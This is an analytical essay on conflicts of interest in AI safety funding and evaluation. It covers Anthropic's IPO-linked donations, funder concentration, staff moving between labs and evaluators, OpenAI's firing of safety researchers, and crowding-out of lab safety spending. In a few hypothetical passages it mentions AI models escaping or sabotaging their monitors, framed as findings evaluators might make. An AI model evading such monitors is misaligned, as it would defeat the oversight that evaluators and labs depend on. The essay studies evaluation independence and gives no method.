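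Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) quotes at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and he sat on its board as a nonvoting observer. Their stake would now be worth billions of dollars. In early 2025, they transferred it to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Any shares they still hold in Meta, formerly Facebook, would also be lab equity.

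Coefficient Giving has admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts the organization's AI safety funding at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. That percentage is a rough guide at best, because the article also gives $336 million as the organization's total for every cause since 2011, which cannot be right if the true total is over $8 billion. Some grantees rely on Coefficient Giving for a much larger share of their funding, including Epoch AI, which got about 96 percent of its itemized donations from it.

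Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He has also been an observer on its board. His role in the round doesn't show how much of the money was his or how many shares he has kept. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, has given $150 million since 2019. If the 30 to 40 percent figure is roughly right, the fund's giving would be at most 18 percent of tracked AI safety funding, and less if some of it went to other causes.

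AI safety groups have already lost one large funder with lab shares. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022, while FTX's Future Fund was giving money to AI safety. FTX collapsed that November after misusing its customers' money. About $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared, and FTX's bankruptcy estate reclaimed some of the money that grantees had already received. A crash of the whole AI industry could stop future donations, but Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, told Transformer that even then nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares.

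### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. That is about 10 percent of the company, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and at that price the pledge is worth:

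1.69 billion × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion

This is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. The founders would keep shares worth another $28 billion, or about $4 billion each.

Anthropic's founders are not legally obliged to give. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They also can't sell their shares yet because of a lock-up, a period after a share offering in which existing holders may not sell. Theirs lasts up to 365 days from November 18, though it may end earlier for some of their shares.

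Anthropic's founders would lose very little control by giving their shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founders can help decide how to vote it as long as they keep at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. Their control is limited, though, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

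An evaluator that accepted one of these donations would therefore be taking money from someone who still had power over the company it was assessing. A founder who had fulfilled the 80 percent pledge would have a smaller financial stake in the findings, but could be just as attached to the company and its plans.

### Staff donations and matching shares

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation program. When an employee pledges shares to charity, Anthropic adds three new shares for each one pledged if the employee has been there longer, or one if the employee is newer. For example, if a longtime employee gives 1,000 shares, the total donation is 4,000 shares, which were worth about $351,000 at the closing price on November 23.

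The matching shares have no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when their holder sells them to an outsider. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion in shares at $95 a share. By that estimate, 70 percent of the total would come from the company.

Donation matching blurs the difference between a gift from a lab's employee and a gift from the lab. A nonprofit might refuse Anthropic's money but accept its employees' donations, reasonably, because individuals have their own views. It could then find that Anthropic had supplied most of a matched donation. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has generally been much stricter.

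Each new share issued for the matching program also slightly dilutes the stakes of Anthropic's other shareholders. Anthropic recorded $2.1 billion in expenses for the program in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of its operating costs.

Much of the money may take years to reach outside groups. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The standard lock-up lasts up to 180 days, until May 17, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Some staff got cash earlier, because in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

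Many will probably give through donor-advised funds, which Anthropic supports by working with providers such as Daffy. A fund can sell donated shares once the restrictions end, or keep them in the hope that their value rises. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out money each year, so donors can be slow to recommend grants. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects this generation of donors to give faster than earlier ones. He told Pollard that people in AI are already giving because they can see the technology's effects, though he has a business interest in encouraging them.

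### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a third source of charitable money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October 2026. It has put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into the fund. The stake was worth about $74 billion on November 23.

The Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than the charity its name suggests, so a grant from the Fund is a grant from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic will not use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

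Anthropic's board decides on the Fund's payments for now. Once the board approves separate rules for the Fund, four people will take over, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026). They are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health nonprofit. Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic. The other three co-founded the company, so none of the four would be an outsider when deciding whether to fund an organization that had criticized it.

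The Fund is unusually sensitive to the share price because it can receive more shares as the price rises. The board may add up to 2 percent of the company to its holdings when the price passes $124.50, which is 50 percent above the offering price, and again after each further rise of 50 percent. The closing price must have been above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above it.

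The Fund's original stake was worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. A 50 percent rise in the share price, to $124.50, could more than double the Fund to about $148 billion, because the original stake would be worth about $105 billion and another 2 percent of the company would add roughly $42 billion.

Outside safety groups may see little of the Fund's money. Anthropic says the Fund could, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic treats safety research as part of its business and funds it internally. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the Fund but found the plans too abstract to judge (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). If the Fund did pay evaluators, the conflict of interest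 would be at least as direct as with evaluation fees.

### What a fall in the share price does to a grantee

Suppose a funder has $10 billion, keeps 60 percent of it in one lab's shares and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year. It starts with $6 billion in lab shares and $4 billion in other investments, so its yearly giving is:

5% × ($6 billion + $4 billion) = $500 million

If the lab's shares fall by 20 percent, the $6 billion becomes $4.8 billion:

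5% × ($4.8 billion + $4 billion) = $440 million

The funder now gives $60 million less each year, a cut of 12 percent.

One of its grantees is an evaluator that receives $5 million a year. The evaluator discovers that the lab's newest model can escape its monitors, and publishing this might cause the 20 percent fall. If the funder then cuts every grant by the same percentage, the evaluator will lose $600,000 a year and the other grantees will lose $59.4 million between them. In a field this small, the evaluator's staff probably know many of the people who would lose money, and some may be friends.

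This incentive is small, because few safety reports move a share price by 20 percent. If the evaluator thinks there is a 1 percent chance of such a fall, its expected loss is $6,000 a year, which is hardly a reason to suppress a serious finding. The much greater risk is that a funder dislikes the finding and withdraws the grant, in which case the evaluator loses the whole $5 million.

The funder has more at stake in the share price. A 20 percent fall would cost it $1.2 billion in assets, so even a 1 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $12 million, more than twice what it pays the evaluator in a year. A funder that cares about safety may gladly accept that risk. But it might also come to think, without consciously calculating, that research on some other problem is a better use of its money, and the evaluator may then never get the grant that would have led to the finding.

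The funder can reduce the conflict by selling lab shares before the evaluator does its work and buying investments that don't move with them:

| Share of assets in the lab before the fall | Yearly giving after a 20% fall | Evaluator's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $440 million | $600,000 |
| 30% | $470 million | $300,000 |
| 10% | $490 million | $100,000 |
| None | $500 million | None |

A funder that sold all its lab shares would have a far weaker financial tie to the labs, but it might still lose money if one of them got bad news. Such news can lower the value of other AI companies, and an ordinary stock-market fund now holds many of them.

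Selling also means giving up possible gains. If the lab's shares doubled, the funder that had kept its 60 percent would have $16 billion and could give $800 million a year, while one that had sold would still give $500 million. Someone who expects AI to become more valuable and more dangerous at the same time may want to have the most money when the danger is greatest. Epoch AI makes a similar argument for holding its own AI stocks. This strategy is sensible for funding pandemic defenses, for example, but harder to defend when the money pays for checks on the same company, because the funder would profit from the success of the company it was paying others to scrutinize.

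Donors whose shares are locked up do not have this choice until at least next spring. After that, they may feel some pressure to sell slowly. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that charities receiving the founders' shares could sell many of them and lower the price, which would hurt every donor still waiting to sell or give.

### Irrevocable gifts and varied views

Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer make money from the Anthropic shares they gave away, whatever happens to the price. That is a good answer to people who doubt these funders' motives, who often point out that the funders stand to get rich from the technology they worry about. Anthropic's founders can't yet give the same answer, because they have pledged their shares but could still change their minds.

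Donors who give up personal profit still have a reason to care about the share price, because a fall in Anthropic's shares could mean fewer grants for the causes they care about. A very generous donor might mind this more than a selfish one would mind losing part of a fortune too large to spend.

Moskovitz and Tuna haven't named the nonprofit or published its holdings, so outsiders don't know whether it has kept the shares or whether it funds any group that assesses Anthropic. Without those facts, outsiders can't apply the SEC's test of appearance. Disclosing the name and holdings would fix much of this problem.

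The funders can also point to their disagreements with the labs. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the Times published a statement from Moskovitz saying that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which has repeatedly lowered its rating of Anthropic.

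Moskovitz and Tallinn took positions that could lower the value of shares they had bought, which is better evidence of independence than a policy statement. But neither position was very likely to affect the share price, since the labs were not going to stop because an investor asked. If one of them funded an investigation that stopped the release of a valuable model, that would be stronger evidence.

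The roughly 2,600 Anthropic employees in the donation program could have an even wider range of opinions, simply because there are so many of them. Some may care mostly about animals or malaria, and some may support groups that their employer dislikes. They also know a great deal about how labs work. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, has criticized effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money. He told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic about the employees using their knowledge of labs to improve their own industry.

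But these donors all chose to work at the same company, and many belong to the same social circles as the people they would fund. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

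Karnofsky led work on the February version of Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That version requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit could own no Anthropic shares and still get most of its budget from people who do. Whether this counts as a financial interest depends on how Anthropic reads the rule. A sensible reading would at least require the nonprofit to disclose the donations.

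Transformer expected donations from Anthropic staff to favor evaluations, alignment research and policy work that fits with the company's approach. It expected little to go to groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want to halt or slow the development of advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

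The rejected application is weak evidence for Elmore's accusation. Coefficient Giving may have doubted that PauseAI's protests work, or thought another group would use the money better. Moskovitz's call for a slowdown also counts somewhat against the accusation. Transformer's forecast is plausible, but most of the staff money hasn't been given out yet. Once it has, researchers could compare what Anthropic employees fund with what similar donors without lab shares fund. If employees avoided groups that wanted to slow the labs and the other donors did not, their ties to Anthropic would be a likely reason, though people who join Anthropic may have already disagreed with those groups.

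### Who decides which groups exist

Few people decide which safety groups get money, and that would still be true if donors sold all their lab shares. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, many of them junior. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for someone who would direct more than $30 million in their first year. The job notice described a shift toward "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", in which staff look for gaps in the field, recruit founders and help start new organizations.

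Starting a new organization may be a very good way for a funder to get useful work done. If nobody is testing whether AI agents can sabotage their monitors, a funder that waits for an application could wait a long time. But a funder that starts an organization also chooses its problem, its founder and often its first budget. The organization can report honestly on everything it studies and still owe its existence to one funder's view of what needs studying. The counterfactual test will usually miss this influence, because nobody can examine the findings of a group that never started.

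The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety, closed the project and described fundraising as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. He argued that the whole system produces too little work that would not happen otherwise. He had reason to be disappointed, and the labs had by then released features similar to his, so the decision may have been correct. A second large funder could still have checked the decision by assessing the project independently.

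Established groups are exposed too. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, when it spent about $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $25 million for Redwood over the years. Nonprofits often record multi-year grants in the year they receive them, so the fall doesn't prove that a funder abandoned Redwood, which also had savings and kept working. But an organization with such irregular income has good reason to consider what its main funder will want when it next applies. The Center for AI Safety, which organized a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

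The US National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million program for AI safety research with Open Philanthropy, so academics who applied to a public agency instead of a private foundation could still be applying for money that Open Philanthropy had helped to provide.

Coefficient Giving admitted its concentrated share of funding in a post that also invited other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". According to Pollard, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

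If 1 percent of the estimated $76 billion in Anthropic staff pledges and matching shares went to AI safety, it would come to $760 million, more than twice the $336 million that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes to Coefficient Giving since 2017. AI safety groups would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on employees of a frontier lab.

The variety of groups the new money supports will depend on who decides where it goes. An employee with a demanding job may not have time to study dozens of small nonprofits. Coefficient Giving offers to do this research for donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy runs funds that serve a similar purpose. Both have expertise that most new donors lack, but if several hundred employees leave their decisions to the same two or three advisers, a group those advisers reject will have almost nowhere else to apply.

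## Staff who move between the labs and outside groups

People who advise AI safety donors often go on to work for a lab or a group they used to fund. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Of their former colleagues, Ajeya Cotra is now at METR and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research. Researchers also move in both directions between labs and evaluation organizations.

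Staff moves between labs and outside groups create ties that don't appear in an organization's financial accounts. A researcher at an evaluation group may hope for a job at the lab she is assessing, or still own shares in it from an earlier job there. She may share an office with the lab's staff, or have learned which risks to worry about from the same people they did.

### Training programs

Many people enter the field through MATS, which had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Fellows do research under mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. The program also supplies people to outside groups. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes a former fellow who wrote in a survey that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

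It is hard to find out how many fellows end up at labs. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and published results for 106 of them, by cohort. With the cohorts combined, about 81 percent were counted as working at a frontier lab and 95 percent at an AI safety organization. Many people must appear in both groups, so neither figure is a placement rate. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

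An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), reported that 78 percent of 72 respondents were doing alignment or control research. Only three alumni from the period said they worked on making AI more capable. But alignment researchers can work at a lab or outside one, so this doesn't settle where alumni work either.

Respondents to the 2025 survey said MATS had helped them by building their research skills (32 respondents), strengthening their résumés (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from their mentor (21). These references matter for independence because a young researcher whose best reference comes from someone at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab, wherever she works next.

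The Anthropic Fellows Program is a more direct route into a lab. Anthropic pays early-career researchers to work on safety projects for several months, mostly with its own staff as mentors, and has hired some of the fellows afterward. This lets Anthropic judge fellows on months of work instead of a few interviews, and few nonprofits can afford to do the same on that scale.

Labs also recruit experienced researchers, often from one another. Elizabeth Barnes of METR once listed from memory 30 people with years of experience in technical safety work who had gone to Anthropic. By her account, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or nonprofits. Her list was not a systematic sample, and she expected it to contain a couple of mistakes. But losing nine experienced researchers would be serious for such small outside groups.

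### How pay compares

METR assesses arguments that depend on the details of how a lab trained its models and built its safeguards, so it wants staff who follow frontier research closely. It has said that this means paying for people who might otherwise work at a lab.

METR's *Careers* page now advertises base pay "competitive with top AI labs". Some openings in the summer of 2026 offered up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. METR had 35 staff at the time. Barnes had earlier said that fundraising limited hiring, but she now said that METR could raise the money it needed and was short of people instead.

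A nonprofit can match a lab's salary but can't offer shares. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had given AI researchers large stock packages, including some stock the researchers could turn into cash within months. Anthropic's staff have since received shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. METR can therefore truthfully advertise competitive base pay even though a recruit would give up most of what she could earn elsewhere. This probably selects for people who care a lot about independence, but it also selects for people who can afford to earn less, including those who already made money at a lab.

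### Five careers

| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | Alignment research at OpenAI | Left in 2022 and founded what became METR |
| Tom Cunningham | Economic research at OpenAI | METR |
| Mikita Balesni | Founding member of Apollo Research | OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2026 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Ran Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| Joe Carlsmith | Led an Open Philanthropy research team on AI risk | Anthropic |

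People can resent a former employer as well as feel loyal to it. Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Readers of METR's work on OpenAI might reasonably want to know this, just as they would if he had left on excellent terms.

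Karnofsky has closer ties to Anthropic than most people who change jobs. He married Daniela Amodei, now the company's president, and joined Anthropic in 2025 after years of running the largest funder of AI safety groups. Many people at those groups got their first grant from an organization he led. A grantee who criticizes Anthropic's safety framework may now be criticizing the work of a former funder, though none of this shows that anyone has treated Anthropic more leniently because of him.

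Carlsmith explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he would help design the document describing how Claude should behave, and that this might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also wanted direct experience of problems he had long written about from a distance. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he was less sure than he would have liked.

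He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thought Anthropic, his new employer, might play an important part in such a catastrophe. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He also accepted that Anthropic might already have too much of the field's talent, and that his move would make this worse.

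Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. These terms are generous for a company employee, but they restrict him on the subject he will know best, and he recognized that informal pressure could affect what he writes about other topics. His post is good evidence of what he thought before he started, but only his later writing can show how free he feels to say things that might disappoint his colleagues.

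### The hope of a future job

A researcher doesn't need any tie to a lab to want one. Suppose she earns $450,000 a year at an evaluator and could earn $1 million at a lab, including shares. If a harsh report cut her chance of getting the lab job from 20 percent to 10 percent, her expected loss would be:

(20% − 10%) × ($1,000,000 − $450,000) = $55,000

That is for each year she would have spent at the lab. It would be a much stronger incentive than the one most evaluators' staff have from a single report's effect on a donor's share price.

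But a harsh report could also help her. Labs need people who can find flaws in their systems, and a clever attack on a lab's monitors would be good evidence that she can. If the report raised her chance of being hired from 20 to 30 percent, she would gain the same $55,000 on average. I expect labs to welcome some kinds of criticism more than others, though.

A lab has more reason to hire someone who found a fault in one of its monitors, which it can fix, than someone who concluded that it should stop training its best model.

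Disclosure does little to address the conflict of interest that arises when an evaluator's staff hope to work at a lab they assess. The evaluator can report that one of its authors has applied to a lab, but it cannot report a hope she has kept to herself. A cooling-off period before she could join a lab she had assessed would do more, because it would make the prospect of a job there less valuable to her.

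### Shares and duties from a past job

Shares are much easier to disclose. If a former lab employee owns $2 million of the lab's stock, a report that lowers the price by 5 percent costs her $100,000. She can tell her new employer exactly what she owns, and she can sell the shares once any restrictions end.

Carlsmith's move set off a debate about whether safety staff should accept shares. One reader asked why he was comfortable with equity when he could lose a huge sum if his own work suggested that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict, but decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. His reason for accepting them was that the money could support donations as well as his own freedom, security and family. He also noted that people can be just as afraid of losing a salary, and that paying safety staff less than other employees could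 push good researchers into other work.

An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity doubted that the equity affected their decisions much, because colleagues with similar charitable aims held so many shares that the employee would have wanted the company to succeed anyway. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Someone else thought that equity could make a safety advocate more persuasive inside the company, since colleagues would know that the advocate stood to lose money too. That may be true, but equity does not help an outside evaluator, whose readers need to know that she has no financial stake in the company.

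Former employees also have to keep their lab's secrets. One who knows that one of the lab's monitors is unreliable may not be able to tell her new colleagues to test it. Her new employer can disclose that she has confidentiality duties, but not what they prevent her from saying.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Signers also had to keep the agreements' existence secret. After the agreements became public that May, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from them. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

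The following month, former OpenAI employees published an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, The Verge reported in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. According to Carlsmith, who thought the agreements were wrong, the company has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

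### Shared offices and friendships

METR shares the Constellation research center in Berkeley with some lab staff, and six of its employees have had desks at Anthropic since October. People who share a building can settle a technical question in person that would take a week by email. They also become friends, and it is unpleasant to write that a friend's safety work is inadequate.

METR has rules for what its staff can discuss in places like Constellation. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with labs and its funding as well as unreleased models. These rules can keep secrets from spreading, but they can't stop staff from picking up one another's opinions. The Anthropic employee in the debate on equity thought that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected someone's outlook at least ten times as much as owning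 shares.

METR warns readers that it has social ties to lab staff, but it doesn't identify which researchers on a report are close to the people whose work they assessed. A list of every friendship would be intrusive, and readers would struggle to judge which ones mattered. Marriages and close family ties are easier to define. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's engagement when it funded OpenAI in 2017, and an evaluator could also keep a researcher from assessing her husband's team.

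### Shared assumptions

People can also share a lab's view of AI without knowing anyone who works there. Kalkar and colleagues argue that recent laws and proposals for independent evaluation concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses too, such as software that screens job applicants. They work for evaluation organizations and might benefit if lawmakers agreed, but the gap they describe is real, because a team that tests only whether a model can escape its developer's control will not discover that an employer's hiring tool rejects qualified people.

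Barnes and a critic of METR have argued about how many of METR's staff came from the existing AI safety community. Barnes said that only two or three had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. The critic recognized about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, including former grantmakers and research fellows. Both could be right, because people can absorb a community's assumptions without holding a technical job in it.

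METR openly states its main assumption, that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, so readers can take it into account. But a disclosure form won't reveal any assumptions that METR's staff haven't noticed. Hiring people from other fields should help more than disclosure. For example, Cunningham also came from a lab, but his background in economics may be more useful here than another alignment researcher's.

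### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI accused the fired researchers of mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies. OpenAI did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR. On October 9, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

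Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for a different reason, which was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been discussing with people at other companies how to keep advanced models' reasoning readable. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

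Wang's case had little to do with METR. She said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, but they have given specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict, and it has not done so in public. Korbak may also have broken a rule that he thought did not apply.

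The letter mainly warned that OpenAI could use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators much more tightly. OpenAI did not end that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. However, its agreement with Apollo Research lets Apollo's team talk freely only to approved employees. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the dismissals influenced that rule, but approved employees who remember them may still be careful when they talk to Apollo's team.

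OpenAI had earlier fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had shared a planning memo with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the company objected to a line about preparing for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he thought merely repeated his team's public mission. In both years, the dispute was partly about what an employee could tell outsiders who were helping with safety, which is a good reason for labs to write down what employees may share before an investigation starts.

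### The case for letting people move

Former lab staff know where a company keeps its records and which of its tests its researchers distrust, and they may know what to ask for. An evaluator without them would depend more on what the lab chose to show it. A ban on former lab employees would have excluded METR's founder, Barnes, who came from OpenAI.

People who move into labs can bring safety concerns with them. Balesni studied misaligned AI at Apollo before working on the same problem at OpenAI. After leaving the British government's institute for OpenAI, Wang came up with the term "pacing", according to the three researchers' letter. The petition Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, later made the term popular. Labs would probably have heard fewer such concerns from their own staff if everyone who worried about AI had stayed outside.

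A ban would also come at a bad time. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, and a bill introduced in Congress in July would require assessments of large developers every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. METR already can't find enough people, even though it offers half-million-dollar salaries. If new evaluators could not hire anyone who had worked at a lab, they would have to train most of their technical staff from scratch, and the labs could still hire the best of them. Temporarily barring former employees from assessing their old company would exclude far fewer people.

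## Outside alignment research as a subsidy to the labs

When a lab hires a researcher who learned her job at a nonprofit, it gets skills that donors paid for. Some people in the field think much outside research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) also subsidizes the labs. The labs need this research, and they don't have to pay for it when they can get it free from others.

The claim is that donors pay for safety work that a lab would otherwise have funded, so part of each gift frees lab money for other uses, such as training more powerful models. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face hack, explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. A lab spends on safety because accidents damage its brand and invite lawsuits and regulation. It keeps spending until another dollar on safety would earn it no more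 than another dollar on making its models more capable. If outsiders then do some of the same safety work, the lab gains less from its own safety spending, so it shifts money to capabilities.

Outside work can subsidize a lab in four ways. It can replace the lab's own safety spending. It may also produce a method that makes the lab's products more useful, which raises revenue even if the safety budget doesn't change. Donors also pay to train future lab employees. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted nearly $40 million to MATS and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, both training programs, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post addressed to donors. Finally, a lab can improve its reputation by citing outside research on its models as a sign that it takes safety seriously. Labs also help outside groups by giving them free tokens.

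### The crowding-out rate

Economists say that a gift crowds out other spending when someone else spends less because of it. Suppose a lab spends 100 on safety and donors add 40. If the lab cuts its own spending by half the gift, it spends 80, total safety spending is 120, and the lab has 20 to use elsewhere. The crowding-out rate, c, is the share of the gift that the lab takes back in this way:

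total safety spending = 100 + (1 − c) × 40

| Crowding-out rate | Lab's own safety spending | Total safety spending | Lab money freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 120 | 160 | −20 |
| 0 | 100 | 140 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

At a rate of 1, donors have in effect given the lab 40 to spend as it likes. At a rate of 0.5, donors pay $2 for each extra dollar of safety work, and at 0.9 they pay $10. A negative rate means the gift leads the lab to spend more on safety, perhaps because outsiders found a problem that it then had to fix.

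### When economists expect full crowding out

The theory comes from research on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. Suppose Anna and Ben each give $100 a year to a lighthouse. The government then taxes each of them $10 and gives the $20 to the lighthouse. If each cuts their own gift by $10, the lighthouse still gets $200 and they have as much left to spend as before. They chose that outcome before the tax, so they have no reason to change it now, and the government's money crowds out their gifts dollar for dollar.

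Peter Warr published a general result of this kind in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). A review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2019), sets out the strict conditions under which it holds. Money must move only among people who already contribute, and nobody can lose so much that they stop contributing. Contributors must also care only about the total, not who provided it.

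A donation to outside safety research isn't like the lighthouse tax, because the lab doesn't pay it. But the same model still predicts a great deal of crowding out. If the lab was already spending more on safety than the donors give, it will act as though someone had added the gift to its own budget. Say the lab has a budget of 2,000 and always wants 5 percent of the available money to go to safety. After donors give 40, it wants:

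5% × (2,000 + 40) = 102

When donors give 40 to outside safety research, the lab cuts its own safety spending from 100 to 62, so total safety spending rises only to 102. The cut offsets 38 of the 40 donated, a crowding-out rate of 95 percent, and the lab can spend that 38 on other things.

The forum post's model is even more pessimistic. If a lab can raise as much capital as it wants, the amount of safety work that maximizes its profit doesn't depend on who pays for it. The crowding-out rate is therefore 1, meaning that outside work replaces an equal amount of the lab's own, and the post concludes that commercially useful safety work has roughly zero impact.

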